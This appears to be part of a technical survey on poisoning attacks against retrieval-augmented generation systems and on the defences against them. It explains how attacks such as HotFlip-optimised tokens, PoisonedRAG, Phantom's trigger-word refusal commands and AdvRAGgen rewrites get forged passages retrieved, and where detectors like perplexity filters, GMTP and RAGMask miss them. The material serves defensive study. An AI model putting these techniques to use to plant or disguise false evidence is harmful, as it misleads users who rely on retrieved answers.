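Larger Qwen3 retrievers were generally harder to fool. The attack succeeded on 25.1% of HotpotQA questions against the smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, and on 11.0% against the largest, with 8 billion. On Natural Questions, though, the 4-billion version was slightly harder to fool than the 8-billion one. Tamber and colleagues found no such trend in a family of reward models, where the 3-billion version was harder to attack than both the 1-billion and the 8-billion versions.

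Nobody has explained GTE's zero in the table. It may reflect real resistance, or gradients may be a poor guide for this model. In the second case, a search without gradients, such as character edits or masked-model swaps, could still succeed, but Li and colleagues tried only HotFlip, which relies on gradients. Unlike most of the other retrievers, GTE lets each token draw on the words after it as well as before it. Li and colleagues converted the smallest Qwen3 retriever to work the same way, but its robustness did not consistently improve. They also noticed that retrievers whose passage vectors point in similar directions tended to be easier to disturb. When they trained the same Qwen3 model to spread its vectors out, average similarity fell from 0.80 to 0.14 on a financial dataset, but the model coped no better with reworded or misspelt questions. GTE's developers have not published enough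 about its training for anyone to trace the cause of the zero.

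## Can training teach a system to reject passages that are relevant but false?

The methods above train a retriever to ignore odd edits and inserted text, but a fluent false passage on the right subject contains neither. There is a simple argument that a retriever cannot learn to reject such passages reliably, and that training a generator to reject them also has limits.

### The argument from relevance

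A retriever learns to score relevance because its training loss rewards a high score for the passage that answers the question, whether or not that passage is true.

A forged passage can easily be more relevant to a question than any genuine one. *Towards More Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives an example about the number of episodes in the fourth season of the television series *Chicago Fire*, which is 23. Contriever's best match in the original knowledge base was a sentence about audience ratings, which scored 1.216. A forged passage that gave the number as 24 scored 1.406.

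A dense retriever embeds each passage before any question arrives, so its encoder has only the passage's text and its own weights to work with. It can therefore distinguish a forgery from the original only by traces of how the forger wrote the text or by facts stored in the weights. Suppose a passage correctly dates the opening of a bridge to 1931, and a forged copy changes the date to 1958. Both passages answer a question about when the bridge opened equally well. If the weights do not store the date, the encoder has no basis for preferring the original.

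Neither way is reliable. An attacker can leave fewer traces by using a better language model, or by changing only the date in a genuine passage. *RAGSentinel* (2026) makes the same point about every defence that relies on surface features of text, because the attacker controls those features. A small encoder also stores few facts, and almost none about the recent events and private records that operators use retrieval to look up.

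Most of the evidence fits the argument. According to *Improve Dense Passage Retrieval with Entailment Tuning* (2024), retrievers can separate irrelevant passages from those that support an answer, but struggle with passages that are on topic but do not support one. Detecting those passages should be easier than detecting false ones, because a forged passage does support an answer. *Unsupervised dense retrieval with conterfactual contrastive learning* (2024) describes training on relevant passages with their key parts altered, but the training was meant to make the encoder more sensitive to relevance.

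Su and colleagues, however, report that DPR, an older retriever trained on labelled pairs of questions and passages, tends to place incorrect passages farther from the question than correct ones. DPR may have memorised some of the answers. It may also have learned what Wikipedia passages look like, which would lead it to place any text from a language model farther away, whether true or false.

Another response is to change what the training rewards. *Beyond Semantic Relevance* (2026) proposes scoring a passage by whether the generator, given that passage, still answers correctly when the question contains a false premise. This score can be computed during training because the correct answers are known. For a new question, the scorer has to predict which passages are strong evidence, and a good forgery resembles strong evidence.

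### A retriever trained on forgeries

In *RAGuard*, Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026) trained a retriever on passages that are relevant but false. Another defence is also called RAGuard, so a clearer label for this one is RAGuard-ZKIP, after the ZKIP filter that forms its second layer. The paper is a July 2026 preprint, and two workshops accepted earlier versions.

They started with MiniLM, a small sentence encoder, and had a language model rewrite correct passages in three ways. Fabrication adds false statements, contradiction reverses a key fact, and faulty reasoning inserts misleading steps. Each training example consists of a question $q$, the correct passage $d^+$ and a wrong passage $d^-$. In 30% of examples the wrong passage is a rewrite of the correct one, and in the rest it is a random clean passage. The triplet loss asks for a gap of at least 0.2 between the two similarity scores:

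$$L=\max\big(0,\;s(q,d^-)-s(q,d^+)+0.2\big)$$

If the correct passage scores 0.80 and its rewrite 0.79, the loss is 0.19. It reaches zero only when the rewrite's score falls to 0.60. A contradiction may differ from the original by one word, so the encoder has to push two nearly identical texts far apart.

Kumar and colleagues count an attack as successful if the poisoned passage outranks the correct one and misleads the generator, GPT-4o mini. They include only questions with a poisoned passage among the retrieved candidates. Multiplying their success rates by the number of such questions gives the number of successful attacks.

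| Test set and share of poison | Questions counted | Successes, ordinary training | Successes, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, 5% | 33 | 2 (0.061) | 3 (0.091) |
| Natural Questions, 10% | 69 | 7 (0.101) | 5 (0.072) |
| Natural Questions, 20% | 139 | 4 (0.029) | 9 (0.065) |
| Natural Questions, 30% | 190 | 10 (0.053) | 13 (0.068) |
| NFCorpus, 30% | 2,481 | about 20 (0.008) | about 17 (0.007) |

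Kumar and colleagues feature the 10% condition in their main results. It is the only condition on Natural Questions in which adversarial training helped, and the improvement was two questions. An approximate 95% interval for the success rate runs from 5% to 20% before training and from 3% to 16% after it, so the data are compatible with a large benefit, no benefit or some harm. In the 5% condition, training appeared to do harm, but the difference was one question. The researchers ran each condition with one random seed, so it is unknown how much the counts would vary between training runs.

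The test on NFCorpus, a set of medical questions and texts, leaves it unclear whether the training carries over to a new subject. Even without poison, the retriever placed the correct passage in the top five for about 2% of questions, so the results cannot show whether it would rank that passage above a forgery.

Adversarial training improved ordinary retrieval on Natural Questions. The share of questions with the correct passage in the top five rose from 28.2% to 30.1% on the clean knowledge base, and from 25.9% to 31.9% with 10% poison. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the rewrites, which resemble real answers, also taught the encoder to rank relevant passages higher. The comparison retriever had trained only against random passages, which are easy to reject, so harder examples of any kind might have given the same gain. Memorisation could also explain the gain, because the recall figures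 cover all 1,000 questions in the Natural Questions set and the paper describes no separate test set. Kumar and colleagues warn that the retriever may have partly memorised which passage belongs to which training question.

They also trained a BERT classifier to detect these forgeries, using labelled pairs of genuine and rewritten passages. It reached an AUROC of about 0.69 on Natural Questions but caught only 22% to 23% of the forgeries. The forgeries therefore contained some traces that adversarial training could learn from, although most had few.

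Even these results come from a favourable test, because the test forgeries were made the same way as the training ones and succeeded on at most 10% of the counted questions with no defence. Kumar and colleagues list PoisonedRAG's passages as a priority for future tests. The *RAGuard* workshop abstract names Contriever as a retriever that could be trained this way, but the preprint reports adversarially trained results only for MiniLM.

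### Training the generator

A generator has two advantages over an encoder. It processes the question and all the retrieved passages together, so a contradiction between passages can affect its answer. It also stores far more facts, since even a 7-billion-parameter model is several hundred times the size of MiniLM.

The argument from relevance still applies in part. If one passage gives 1931, another gives 1958, and the model has not stored the date in its weights, it can rely only on how the passages are written and how many agree, both of which an attacker can influence. Higher accuracy after training could therefore mean that the model relies more on stored facts or that it has learned to recognise one attacker's style, and only the first would help against a new attacker.

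Researchers began by teaching models to label false passages. *Why So Gullible?* (2023), by Giwon Hong and colleagues, describes a discriminator trained inside an answering model to flag passages that the researchers had altered. They also added its labels to a prompt for GPT-3.5, to combine the discriminator's precision with the larger model's knowledge. RAAT (Fang and colleagues, 2024) trains one model to answer questions and identify noisy passages. Both methods use forgeries made by the researchers, who do not adapt them as the model improves.

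*ATM* adds a forger that does. Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *ATM*, train two language models against each other: an attacker built on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, and a generator built on Llama 2 7B. The generator first goes through ordinary fine-tuning on question answering. Each round of the loop then has four steps:

1. The attacker receives a question and a genuine passage, and writes several fabricated passages that resemble it.
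2. The generator receives each fabrication alone, and the program measures how unlikely it now finds the correct answer.
3. The attacker trains to write more passages like the most misleading one and fewer like the least misleading one.
4. The updated attacker's fabrications go into the list of genuine passages in shuffled order, and the generator trains to give the correct answer anyway.

The measure in the second step is perplexity. For a correct answer $a$ of $T$ tokens and a fabrication $d'$, it is

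$$\text{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(a_t\mid a_{<t},q,d')\Big)$$

If the generator gives each token of a two-token answer a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2. If a fabrication lowers both probabilities to 0.1, the perplexity rises to 10. The third step uses direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the preferred text relative to the rejected text while keeping the attacker model close to its original version.

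The generator's loss compares the genuine list of passages, $D$, with the attacked list, $D'$:

$$L=-\sum_{t}\log P(a_t\mid a_{<t},q,D')+\alpha\sum_{t}D_{\text{KL}}\big[P(\cdot\mid a_{<t},q,D)\,\big\|\,P(\cdot\mid a_{<t},q,D')\big]$$

The first term is low when the generator answers correctly despite the fabrications. The second, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, is low when the generator's word-by-word probabilities are the same with and without the fabrications. Zhu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.2.

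### What ATM learned, and what carried over

Each test question came with ten passages, five retrieved from Wikipedia and five fabricated by a language model, by default Mixtral 8x7B, which was not used in training. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly match the reference answer. PopQA is a question set that Zhu and colleagues kept out of training, and RetRobust is an earlier 13-billion-parameter model trained to handle irrelevant passages.

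| Questions and fabricating model | ATM before the loop | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 | RetRobust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, Mixtral 8x7B | 46.3 | 49.5 | 54.2 | 53.7 | 47.3 |
| Natural Questions, Mixtral 8x22B | 48.0 | 49.8 | 52.8 | 54.3 | 53.5 |
| Natural Questions, Llama 3 70B | 41.4 | 43.7 | 44.1 | 46.3 | 49.1 |
| PopQA, Mixtral 8x7B | 34.1 | 42.1 | 37.6 | 40.2 | 37.7 |

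The loop improved accuracy against all three fabricating models, so the generator did not simply learn the attacker's style. Llama 3 70B's fabrications still did more damage than those of either Mixtral model, and RetRobust coped with them better than ATM did, although its training had not targeted forgeries. RetRobust is almost twice the size of ATM, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method.

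The gains also carried over to PopQA, but peaked after one round. The second round erased more than half of the improvement there, while still helping on Natural Questions. This looks like overfitting to the training datasets, although Zhu and colleagues report no repeated runs that would rule out chance. Two rounds added only about two points on each of the other two training datasets, TriviaQA and WebQuestions.

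Ordinary fine-tuning explains much of ATM's advantage over the unmodified Llama 2. It raised accuracy on Natural Questions, measured as the share of responses that contain the correct answer, from 33.2% to 49.7%, and two rounds of the adversarial loop then raised it to 57.7%. The Kullback–Leibler term also mattered, since without it three rounds of training on fabrications raised the exact-match score by less than two points. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the score fell below its starting value.

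Zhu and colleagues tested the generator on fabrications from off-the-shelf models, so the scores do not show how it copes with the hardest case, the attacker trained to defeat it. They also measured only how often answers were correct, not how often a wrong answer was the one the forger intended. Their method does not make the fabrications agree on one false answer, whereas PoisonedRAG's five passages do. *CoER* (2026) defends against injected instructions with a later version of the loop, training the defender against earlier attackers as well as the current one.

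### Useless passages and hostile ones

Researchers often describe both irrelevant and false passages as noise, but a model needs to handle them differently. It can cope with irrelevant passages by ignoring those that contain no answer, but this doesn't protect it against false passages that clearly state one.

Tu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *RbFT*, a peer-reviewed paper, measured the two separately. They fine-tuned two 3-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5, on two tasks: labelling each passage as helpful, off the point, irrelevant or false, and answering the question despite the bad passages. The false passages came from Llama 3.2 3B, which first invented a wrong answer and then rewrote the genuine passages to support it. These are the exact-match scores for Llama, averaged over Natural Questions, HotpotQA and TriviaQA:

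| The five passages given to the model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| As retrieved | 43.8 | 48.4 |
| All on a related topic but without the answer | 16.9 | 31.1 |
| All irrelevant | 7.1 | 28.2 |
| All rewritten to support a false answer | 9.0 | 33.8 |

Without any passages, the untrained model scored 26.5. When Tu and colleagues replaced only about two of the five passages, forgeries lowered the untrained model's score by 11.0 points, and on-topic passages without the answer lowered it by 5.6. Training almost removed that difference. The trained model scored 44.2 with forgeries and 44.5 with on-topic passages that lacked the answer.

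Surprisingly, the last row of the table shows that the trained model did better with five forgeries than with five genuine but unhelpful passages, and better than the untrained model did with no passages. The forgeries keep the accurate text around the original answer, and Tu and colleagues suggest that such context can help a model recall facts from its training. The small model that rewrote the passages may also have left the correct answer in some of them.

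A third explanation is that the model learned to recognise this particular kind of rewriting. The experiment cannot rule this out, because training and testing used the same three datasets and the same method of forging passages. Tu and colleagues also trained one version only on labelling forgeries and answering clean questions, and another only on answering from bad passages. With five forgeries, the first scored 22.7 and the second 30.3, so learning to label forgeries helped less than practice at answering despite them.

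### Training a model to fall back on what it knows

Training can also teach a generator to rely on its stored knowledge when the passages conflict with it. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) describes one such method, Knowledgeable-R1, which uses reinforcement learning. The model produces several answers, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely.

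For each question, the model answers some of the time with the passages and some of the time without them. The program then evaluates the answers from stored knowledge as if the model had given them with the passages present, and pools them with the answers that used the passages. Each stored-knowledge answer $i$, with reward $R_i$, receives the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)+\varepsilon}$$

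where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant. Suppose four answers based on false passages earn 0 and four from stored knowledge earn 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the second group gets an advantage of +1 and becomes more likely. When the passages are right and stored knowledge is wrong, the stored answers get −1, but the method multiplies that penalty by a factor as low as 0.01. This keeps the model from abandoning its own knowledge merely because passages are usually right.

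The main test used ConFiQA, a set of questions with passages altered to support false answers. The accuracy figures below are for Qwen2.5 7B when all the evidence is false.

| Training and context | One-step questions | Multi-step questions | Multiple conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, no passages | 32.3% | 25.9% | 25.8% |
| None, false passages | 11.3% | 13.5% | 8.1% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, false passages | 26.0% | 26.9% | 19.7% |
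| Knowledgeable-R1, false passages | 29.4% | 43.9% | 37.3% |

On one-step questions, the trained model still did slightly worse with false passages than the untrained model did with none. The gain also depended heavily on what the model already knew. When it knew the answer to a one-step question, accuracy with false passages rose from 28.5% to 66.0%, although ordinary reinforcement learning reached 62.5%. When both its knowledge and the passages were wrong, accuracy was 11.9%.

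The argument from relevance predicts this result. Training helps most on questions the model could have answered without retrieval, but an attacker can choose a target the model has no stored knowledge of, such as a new product or an internal policy. A model that relies more on stored knowledge may also reject genuine updates, so the method gives extra weight to passage-based answers when both sources are correct. With true passages, accuracy on one-step questions was 80.9% with training and 74.4% without it.

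Knowledgeable-R1 also improved accuracy on two datasets it was not trained on. Accuracy rose from 22.5% to 37.5% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and from 6.4% to 12.0% on MuSiQue, while ordinary reinforcement learning reached 34.0% and 11.8%. The passages in those datasets mix real evidence with distractors, so the result shows that resistance to useless passages carries over to new datasets, but it is little evidence of resistance to forged ones.

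### Newer models

More capable models can resist some forgeries without special training. Su and colleagues gave six models a single forged passage and compared a neutral prompt with a sceptical one, which told the model to use its own judgement if the passage seemed wrong. The sceptical prompt generally helped GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3 70B, but could make GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B worse. With either prompt, every model did worse than with no passage. All six models date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the effect may differ now.

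The quality of the genuine evidence also mattered. When Su and colleagues added more retrieved passages alongside one forgery, accuracy hardly changed. When they added passages written to state the correct answer directly, these consistently offset the forgeries. Unlike a forgery, which answers the question outright, the passages that a retriever finds often answer it only indirectly.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Selective Evidence Adoption from Contaminated Retrieval*, a July 2026 preprint, Chen, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 4B, the newest base model in this line of work, on 1,170 questions. The search results for these questions mix the necessary evidence with wrong summaries, outdated claims, bad advice and injected instructions. An answer earns +1 if it is correct, complete and free of the planted material, −1 if it adopts any of that material, and 0 otherwise.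 They tested the model on 325 different questions, all from HotpotQA.

Before training, the model already answered 84.9% of the questions correctly and completely. Only 22.5% of its responses did so while also avoiding every planted phrase, and the better of two training variants raised this to 26.5%. That gain could plausibly be due to chance, since its p-value was 0.024 before correction and 0.217 after correction for the nine comparisons that Chen and colleagues had planned. The 22.5% and 26.5% figures also understate the model's resistance, because a response can fail for mentioning a planted phrase in its reasoning before giving a correct answer.

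Chen and colleagues always included all the facts needed for the answer in the context, whereas a successful poisoning attack can push out every genuine passage. Even with those facts present, training did not reduce how often the model followed injected instructions. The original model followed them in 14 of 275 cases, and the two trained versions in 18 and 16.

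## What marks a single poisoned passage as unusual?

Detection requires no change to the retriever or the generator, and the simplest detectors score each passage on its own. Such scoring works if making a passage rank highly or state a false answer leaves a measurable trace. The trace depends on the method of attack, so a detector that catches almost all of one kind of poison can miss almost all of another.

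### Improbable wording

A perplexity filter removes passages whose perplexity is above a threshold. The measure is the one that ATM applies to answers, here computed over a whole passage $x$ of $T$ tokens:

$$\text{PPL}(x)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(x_t\mid x_{<t})\Big)$$

Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the tokens' probabilities. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.2, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.05, their product is 0.00025 and the perplexity is about 8. If every token has a probability of 0.001, the perplexity is 1,000.

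Optimised strings score high because the attacker's search chooses tokens for their effect on the passage's vector and ignores whether they fit together. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP*, tested a perplexity filter on 200 questions from each of Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO. They used two retrievers, Contriever and DPR, and three attacks:

- The white-box version of PoisonedRAG puts 30 tokens optimised with HotFlip in front of a fluent false statement. One of its passages opens with "dade approved sweaters none cheerleading champaign".
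- Phantom targets every question that contains a trigger word, in this case "iPhone". Its passages combine optimised tokens with a command to refuse to answer.
- AdvDecoding has the same aim, but a language model proposes the tokens, and the attack selects them for naturalness as well as for similarity to the question. The results are strange but readable, such as a sentence that credits Steven Spielberg with creating the iPhone.

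The filter removed passages whose GPT-2 perplexity exceeded 200. It caught at least 99.6% of the PoisonedRAG passages that reached the top ten and all of the Phantom passages. It caught between 2% and 87% of the AdvDecoding passages, depending on the dataset and retriever. Kim and colleagues based the threshold on an earlier study in which HotFlip text always scored above 1,000, so the threshold left a wide margin for catching gibberish.

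Fluent false text has no such margin when a language model writes it, because the model chooses likely tokens and another language model will usually assign them a high probability. *RAGPart & RAGMask* shows the difference in average perplexity, also computed with GPT-2. FiQA is a set of financial questions. The ranges cover four retrievers because HotFlip produces different tokens for each.

| Text | Natural Questions | FiQA |
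|---|---|---|
| Clean passages | 143 | 143 |
| HotFlip tokens added in one place | 113 to 5,726 | 86 to 466 |
| HotFlip tokens spread through the passage | 392 to 12,021 | 252 to 1,095 |
| Target question added | 119 | 100 |
| AdvRAGgen | 74 | 53 |

AdvRAGgen trains a language model to reword an irrelevant passage so that the retriever ranks it highly, and penalises the model for copying the question. The reworded passages are more predictable on average than clean text, so a filter that removes unpredictable text could catch them only by lowering its threshold so far that it also removed many clean passages. Adding the question to a passage also lowers its average unpredictability, because a question is an ordinary sentence.

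HotFlip's passages had their lowest perplexity in attacks on multilingual E5, where it succeeded on only 18% of Natural Questions items. In a smaller test, a longer search raised the success rate to 90%, but the perplexity of those stronger passages is unknown. Passages from the vector-based attack by Li, Lupart and colleagues had an average perplexity of 189, so a threshold of 200 would let many of them through too.

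An attacker can also hide a few strange tokens in a long passage. If 90 tokens have a perplexity of 20 and another ten have a perplexity of 1,000, the whole passage has a perplexity of only about 30. A filter that scores the passage in blocks of ten tokens would still find one block at 1,000. Cheng and colleagues' RAGuard, which is unrelated to RAGuard-ZKIP, uses this kind of chunk-wise perplexity. It also tests for unusually high similarity to the question, since a passage that copies the question matches it more closely than ordinary text does. The perplexity test is suited to catching short optimised strings and the similarity test to catching copied questions, but a fluent false paragraph in the attacker's own words could pass both.

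A perplexity filter needs clean passages from the same knowledge base to set its threshold, but no examples of poison. Part numbers, chemical names and tables have high perplexity even when they are genuine, so a threshold chosen on Wikipedia may remove too many genuine passages from a technical archive. The chunk-wise version needs a sample that shows how much perplexity normally varies within a passage.

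### Improbable words that drive retrieval

GMTP, short for gradient-based masked token probability, looks only at the words that contribute most to a passage's retrieval score. Masked language models such as BERT learn to fill in a hidden word using the text on both sides of it. GMTP uses one to check whether the important words belong where they are:

1. For each token $t$ in the passage, compute how strongly a small change to its embedding $e_t$ would change the similarity score. This is the length of the gradient, $g_t=\lVert\nabla_{e_t}\,\text{sim}(q,d)\rVert_2$, where $q$ is the question and $d$ the passage.
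2. Keep the tokens with above-average values of $g_t$, up to a maximum of ten.
3. Hide each of these tokens in turn and record the probability that BERT gives to the original token.
4. Average the five lowest probabilities. Kim and colleagues call the result the P-score.
5. Remove the passage if its P-score is below the threshold.

The threshold is a fraction $\lambda$ of the average P-score over 1,000 training questions paired with relevant passages. With DPR on Natural Questions, the average was 0.225, so the default $\lambda$ of 0.1 gives a threshold of 0.0225. If a passage's five lowest probabilities are 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05, its P-score is 0.21 and GMTP keeps the passage. If four of the five are 0.0001 and the fifth is 0.01, the P-score is about 0.002 and GMTP removes it.

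Step 4 averages several tokens because genuine passages also contain unpredictable words, such as surnames and dates. Kim and colleagues found that averaging too few tokens removed relevant passages, while averaging too many included the natural words of a poisoned passage and let it through.

GMTP removed 96.7% to 100% of the poisoned passages retrieved across all three attacks, both retrievers and all three datasets. AdvDecoding's passages were fairly readable overall, but GMTP detected them because the tokens that made them rank highly still fit poorly with the surrounding text. Poisoned passages had average P-scores of at most 0.006, compared with at least 0.138 for clean passages. In one PoisonedRAG test, with Contriever on Natural Questions and Llama 2 7B as the generator, GMTP cut the attack success rate from 84.5% to 4.5%. A language model judged whether each response gave the attacker's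 answer.

The reported false-positive rate was between 2.3% and 5.1%, but the effect on answers could be larger, since losing a passage matters more when it contains the answer. With Contriever on MS MARCO and no attack, GMTP lowered nDCG@10 (on a scale from 0 to 1) from 0.515 to 0.386 and the share of correct answers from 71.0% to 59.5%. The perplexity filter lowered nDCG@10 only to 0.505.

Kim and colleagues also varied the number of tokens that the PoisonedRAG attack optimised. They made 1,000 poisoned passages for 200 questions. The last column below is calculated from their counts for DPR on Natural Questions.

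| Optimised tokens per passage | Poisoned passages in the top ten | Share removed by GMTP | Poisoned passages left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 282 | 50.4% | about 140 |
| 5 | 571 | 96.3% | about 21 |
| 10 | 678 | 99.9% | about 1 |
| 30 | 773 | 100% | 0 |

When attackers optimised passages less, fewer were retrieved, but far more remained after filtering. Some of the false statements ranked highly with almost no optimisation, as in Zou and colleagues' tests. Kim and colleagues did not test GMTP on fluent false text without optimised tokens, and they expect it to struggle there. GMTP is therefore suited to detecting attacks that force otherwise unsuitable text into the results, including those that try to make the wording look natural.

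GMTP does not depend heavily on matched reference data. When Kim and colleagues set the threshold with random passages instead of relevant ones, the average P-score for DPR on Natural Questions fell from 0.225 to 0.075, but GMTP still removed at least 98.1% of poisoned passages in every setting. Even the lower threshold was far above most poisoned passages' scores. The operator needs access to the retriever's gradients, which a commercial embedding service may not provide.

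### Similarity that depends on a few words

RAGMask also looks for the words that make a passage rank highly, but it doesn't measure how probable they are. It hides a short run of tokens and measures how far the similarity score falls. If an attacker has added words to an irrelevant passage to get it retrieved, hiding those words should lower the score sharply.

The procedure first retrieves more passages than the generator needs. It divides each passage into segments of $m$ tokens and hides one segment at a time. If $v$ is the original similarity and $v'$ the similarity with a segment hidden, RAGMask deletes the segment when

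$$v-v'\geq\delta$$

RAGMask then reranks the shortened passages and passes the best ones to the generator. Suppose a passage scores 0.84 and $\delta$ is 0.05. Hiding three of its segments one at a time gives scores of 0.83, 0.82 and 0.71. RAGMask deletes only the third segment, because hiding it lowers the score by more than $\delta$. The passage may then rank too low to reach the generator. The method cleans passages without labelling any as poisoned, so it has no miss rate or false-positive rate in the usual sense.

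*RAGPart & RAGMask* describes tests on 512 questions. For each one, the attacker took three random irrelevant passages and added text meant to get them retrieved. An attack succeeded if at least one was retrieved. Without a defence, success rates ranged from 10% to 95% across four retrievers, four attacks and two datasets. With RAGMask, no rate was above 9%. The attacks were the two forms of HotFlip, the copied question and AdvRAGgen, so the method also worked against fluent additions that perplexity filters miss.

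RAGMask can also delete the words that make a genuine passage useful. The share of questions with at least one genuine relevant passage in the results fell by 9 to 20 percentage points. Those figures come from a table labelled with one-token segments, while the attack results come from one labelled with ten-token segments, so the two may not describe the same configuration. A separate test on FiQA gives both measures for ten-token segments against AdvRAGgen:

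| Threshold $\delta$ | Questions with a genuine passage retrieved | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 74% | 95% |
| 0.01 | 66% | 7% |
| 0.05 | 73% | 28% |
| 0.1 | 74% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 74% | 57% |

A low threshold stops most attacks but loses some genuine results. In the last row, RAGMask should leave almost every passage unchanged, because hiding ten tokens should rarely lower a similarity score by 0.5. Yet the attack success rate is 38 points lower than with no defence, so some of the apparent protection may come from something other than the deletions.

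The starting passages in these tests were unrelated to the questions, so almost all their similarity came from the added poison. A passage stating that the capital of France is Berlin needs no added words to rank highly, and *RAGPart & RAGMask* lists such falsehoods as something defences at the retrieval stage cannot address. The method is suited to detecting unrelated advertisements or commands that an attacker has made retrievable, but not relevant false claims. It runs without a clean reference set, but the operator needs questions with known relevant passages to choose $\delta$ without harming ordinary retrieval.

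### The length of a passage's vector

Some detectors use only the passage's embedding. The simplest measures the length of the embedding vector, $\lVert p\rVert_2$, and removes passages above a threshold. Passages optimised against a dot-product retriever may stand out, because a longer vector can produce a higher retrieval score.

Kim and colleagues used thresholds of 1.7 for Contriever and 13 for DPR. With Contriever, the filter removed at least 95.3% of the poison from all three attacks. With DPR, the removal rate ranged from −2.8% to 13.4%. The rate can be negative because the system replaces each removed passage with the next one in the ranking, which may also be poisoned.

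Even with Contriever, this filter worsened retrieval when there was no attack, lowering nDCG@10 on HotpotQA from 0.604 to 0.383. Xian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) observed in *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains* that Contriever tends to give longer texts longer vectors. This may be one reason for the drop, since the filter may partly separate passages by length. Setting its threshold requires clean passages embedded with the same retriever, preferably similar in length to those it will screen. The filter suits HotFlip attacks on a retriever like Contriever, but an operator would have to check that it separates poisoned passages from clean ones before using it with any other retriever.

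### The direction of a passage's vector

Xian and colleagues developed a detector that also uses a vector's direction. To attack medical question answering, they made poisoned passages by taking a target question and appending text an attacker might want to spread, such as a stranger's contact details or a false diagnosis. They tested 225 combinations of three knowledge bases, three retrievers, five question sets and five kinds of appended text. The poisoned passage ranked first or second for 58% to 100% of questions, even though the appended text was often unrelated to medicine.

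Their explanation is geometric. Let $f(q)$ be the question's vector and $t$ the appended text. When the question and the text have nearly perpendicular vectors, appending the text adds a shift $u$ that is nearly perpendicular to $f(q)$:

$$f(q\oplus t)\approx f(q)+u,\qquad f(q)\cdot u\approx 0$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means that one text follows the other. Taking the dot product with the question gives

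$$f(q)\cdot f(q\oplus t)\approx f(q)\cdot f(q)$$

so the appended text barely affects the passage's score. In one test with Contriever, a question's dot product with itself averaged 2.95, and appending text changed it by only 0.05 to 0.13 on average.

A poisoned passage is unusual because it is much closer to the question than clean passages are. For one set of medical exam questions embedded with Contriever, the average dot product between a question and itself was 3.49, while the five best clean passages averaged 0.98 with the question. The angle between questions and retrieved passages was about 70°.

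Ordinary distance from the average may not reveal a poisoned passage, because clean vectors spread widely in some directions and hardly at all in others. Mahalanobis distance adjusts for this spread. Suppose clean passages have a standard deviation of 2 in one direction and 0.2 in another. A passage 2 units from the average in the first direction has a squared Mahalanobis distance of $(2/2)^2=1$. A passage 1 unit away in the second direction has a squared distance of $(1/0.2)^2=25$. The second passage is far more unusual, even though it is closer to the average by ordinary distance.

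The defender first embeds an anchor set of clean passages associated with the questions to protect. If $\mu$ is the average of their vectors and $S$ their covariance matrix, which records the spread in every direction, the suspicion score of a new vector $x$ is

$$s(x)=(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma_\beta^{-1}(x-\mu),\qquad \Sigma_\beta=(1-\beta)S+\beta\,\frac{\text{Tr}(S)}{d}\,I$$

Here $d$ is the number of dimensions, $\text{Tr}(S)$ is the total variance and $I$ is the identity matrix. The term with $\beta$ adds a little spread in every direction. Without it, a limited anchor set can have almost no spread in some directions, which makes the calculation unstable.

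The detector flags a passage that scores above the 95th percentile of the anchor set. With MedCPT and SPECTER, two retrievers trained on biomedical and scientific text, it caught more than 98% of the poisoned passages, while detection by vector length caught less than 50%. With Contriever, both methods caught more than 95%. Xian and colleagues also report a detection rate above 95% against PoisonedRAG. Their plots cover three of the five kinds of appended text, and they describe the results for the other two as similar.

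The threshold is set to flag about 5% of the anchor passages. If the detector flags new clean passages at the same rate and the errors are independent, it would remove at least one of five clean passages on about 23% of questions. The rate for new passages could be higher, because the average and covariance are computed from the anchor passages. Xian and colleagues report how much poison the detector catches but not how many new clean passages it flags.

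The detector is meant to screen texts before they enter the knowledge base. A clean passage may score as an outlier simply because the anchor set has no texts on its subject. An operator therefore needs anchors for every subject the knowledge base covers, and must be sure that none of them is already poisoned.

The geometric explanation is also weaker for MedCPT than for Contriever. Xian and colleagues argue that clean passages tend to be nearly perpendicular to the question, but the average angles with MedCPT were only 41° to 53°. The detector still worked well with MedCPT, so poisoned passages probably differ from clean ones in directions that this explanation does not cover.

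All 225 set-ups used passages that begin with the target question, so the detector may be flagging passages because they look like questions. It clearly suits the question-prefix attack, but a false paragraph that reads like a normal reference text has no obvious reason to fall outside the anchor distribution. This is a serious concern because Kumar and Sahaym found that the prefix makes detectors look more effective than they are.

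Directional relative shifts (DRS) measures how far a passage departs from the clean average along the directions in which clean passages vary least. The Mahalanobis distance also gives these directions the most weight, because it divides by the spread in each direction. DRS suits attacks that push a passage's vector in these directions, and it also depends on a representative clean sample.

### Words shared with the question and answer

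FilterRAG targets a habit of PoisonedRAG's passages, which repeat the words of the question and of the false answer. Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues, in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, have a small language model answer the question from each passage separately. They then measure how densely the passage $d$ repeats words from the question $q$ and the resulting answer $a$:

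$$\text{Freq-Density}(d)=\frac{\sum_{w\in(q\oplus a)\cap d}\text{Freq}(w,d)}{\text{UniqueWords}(d)}$$

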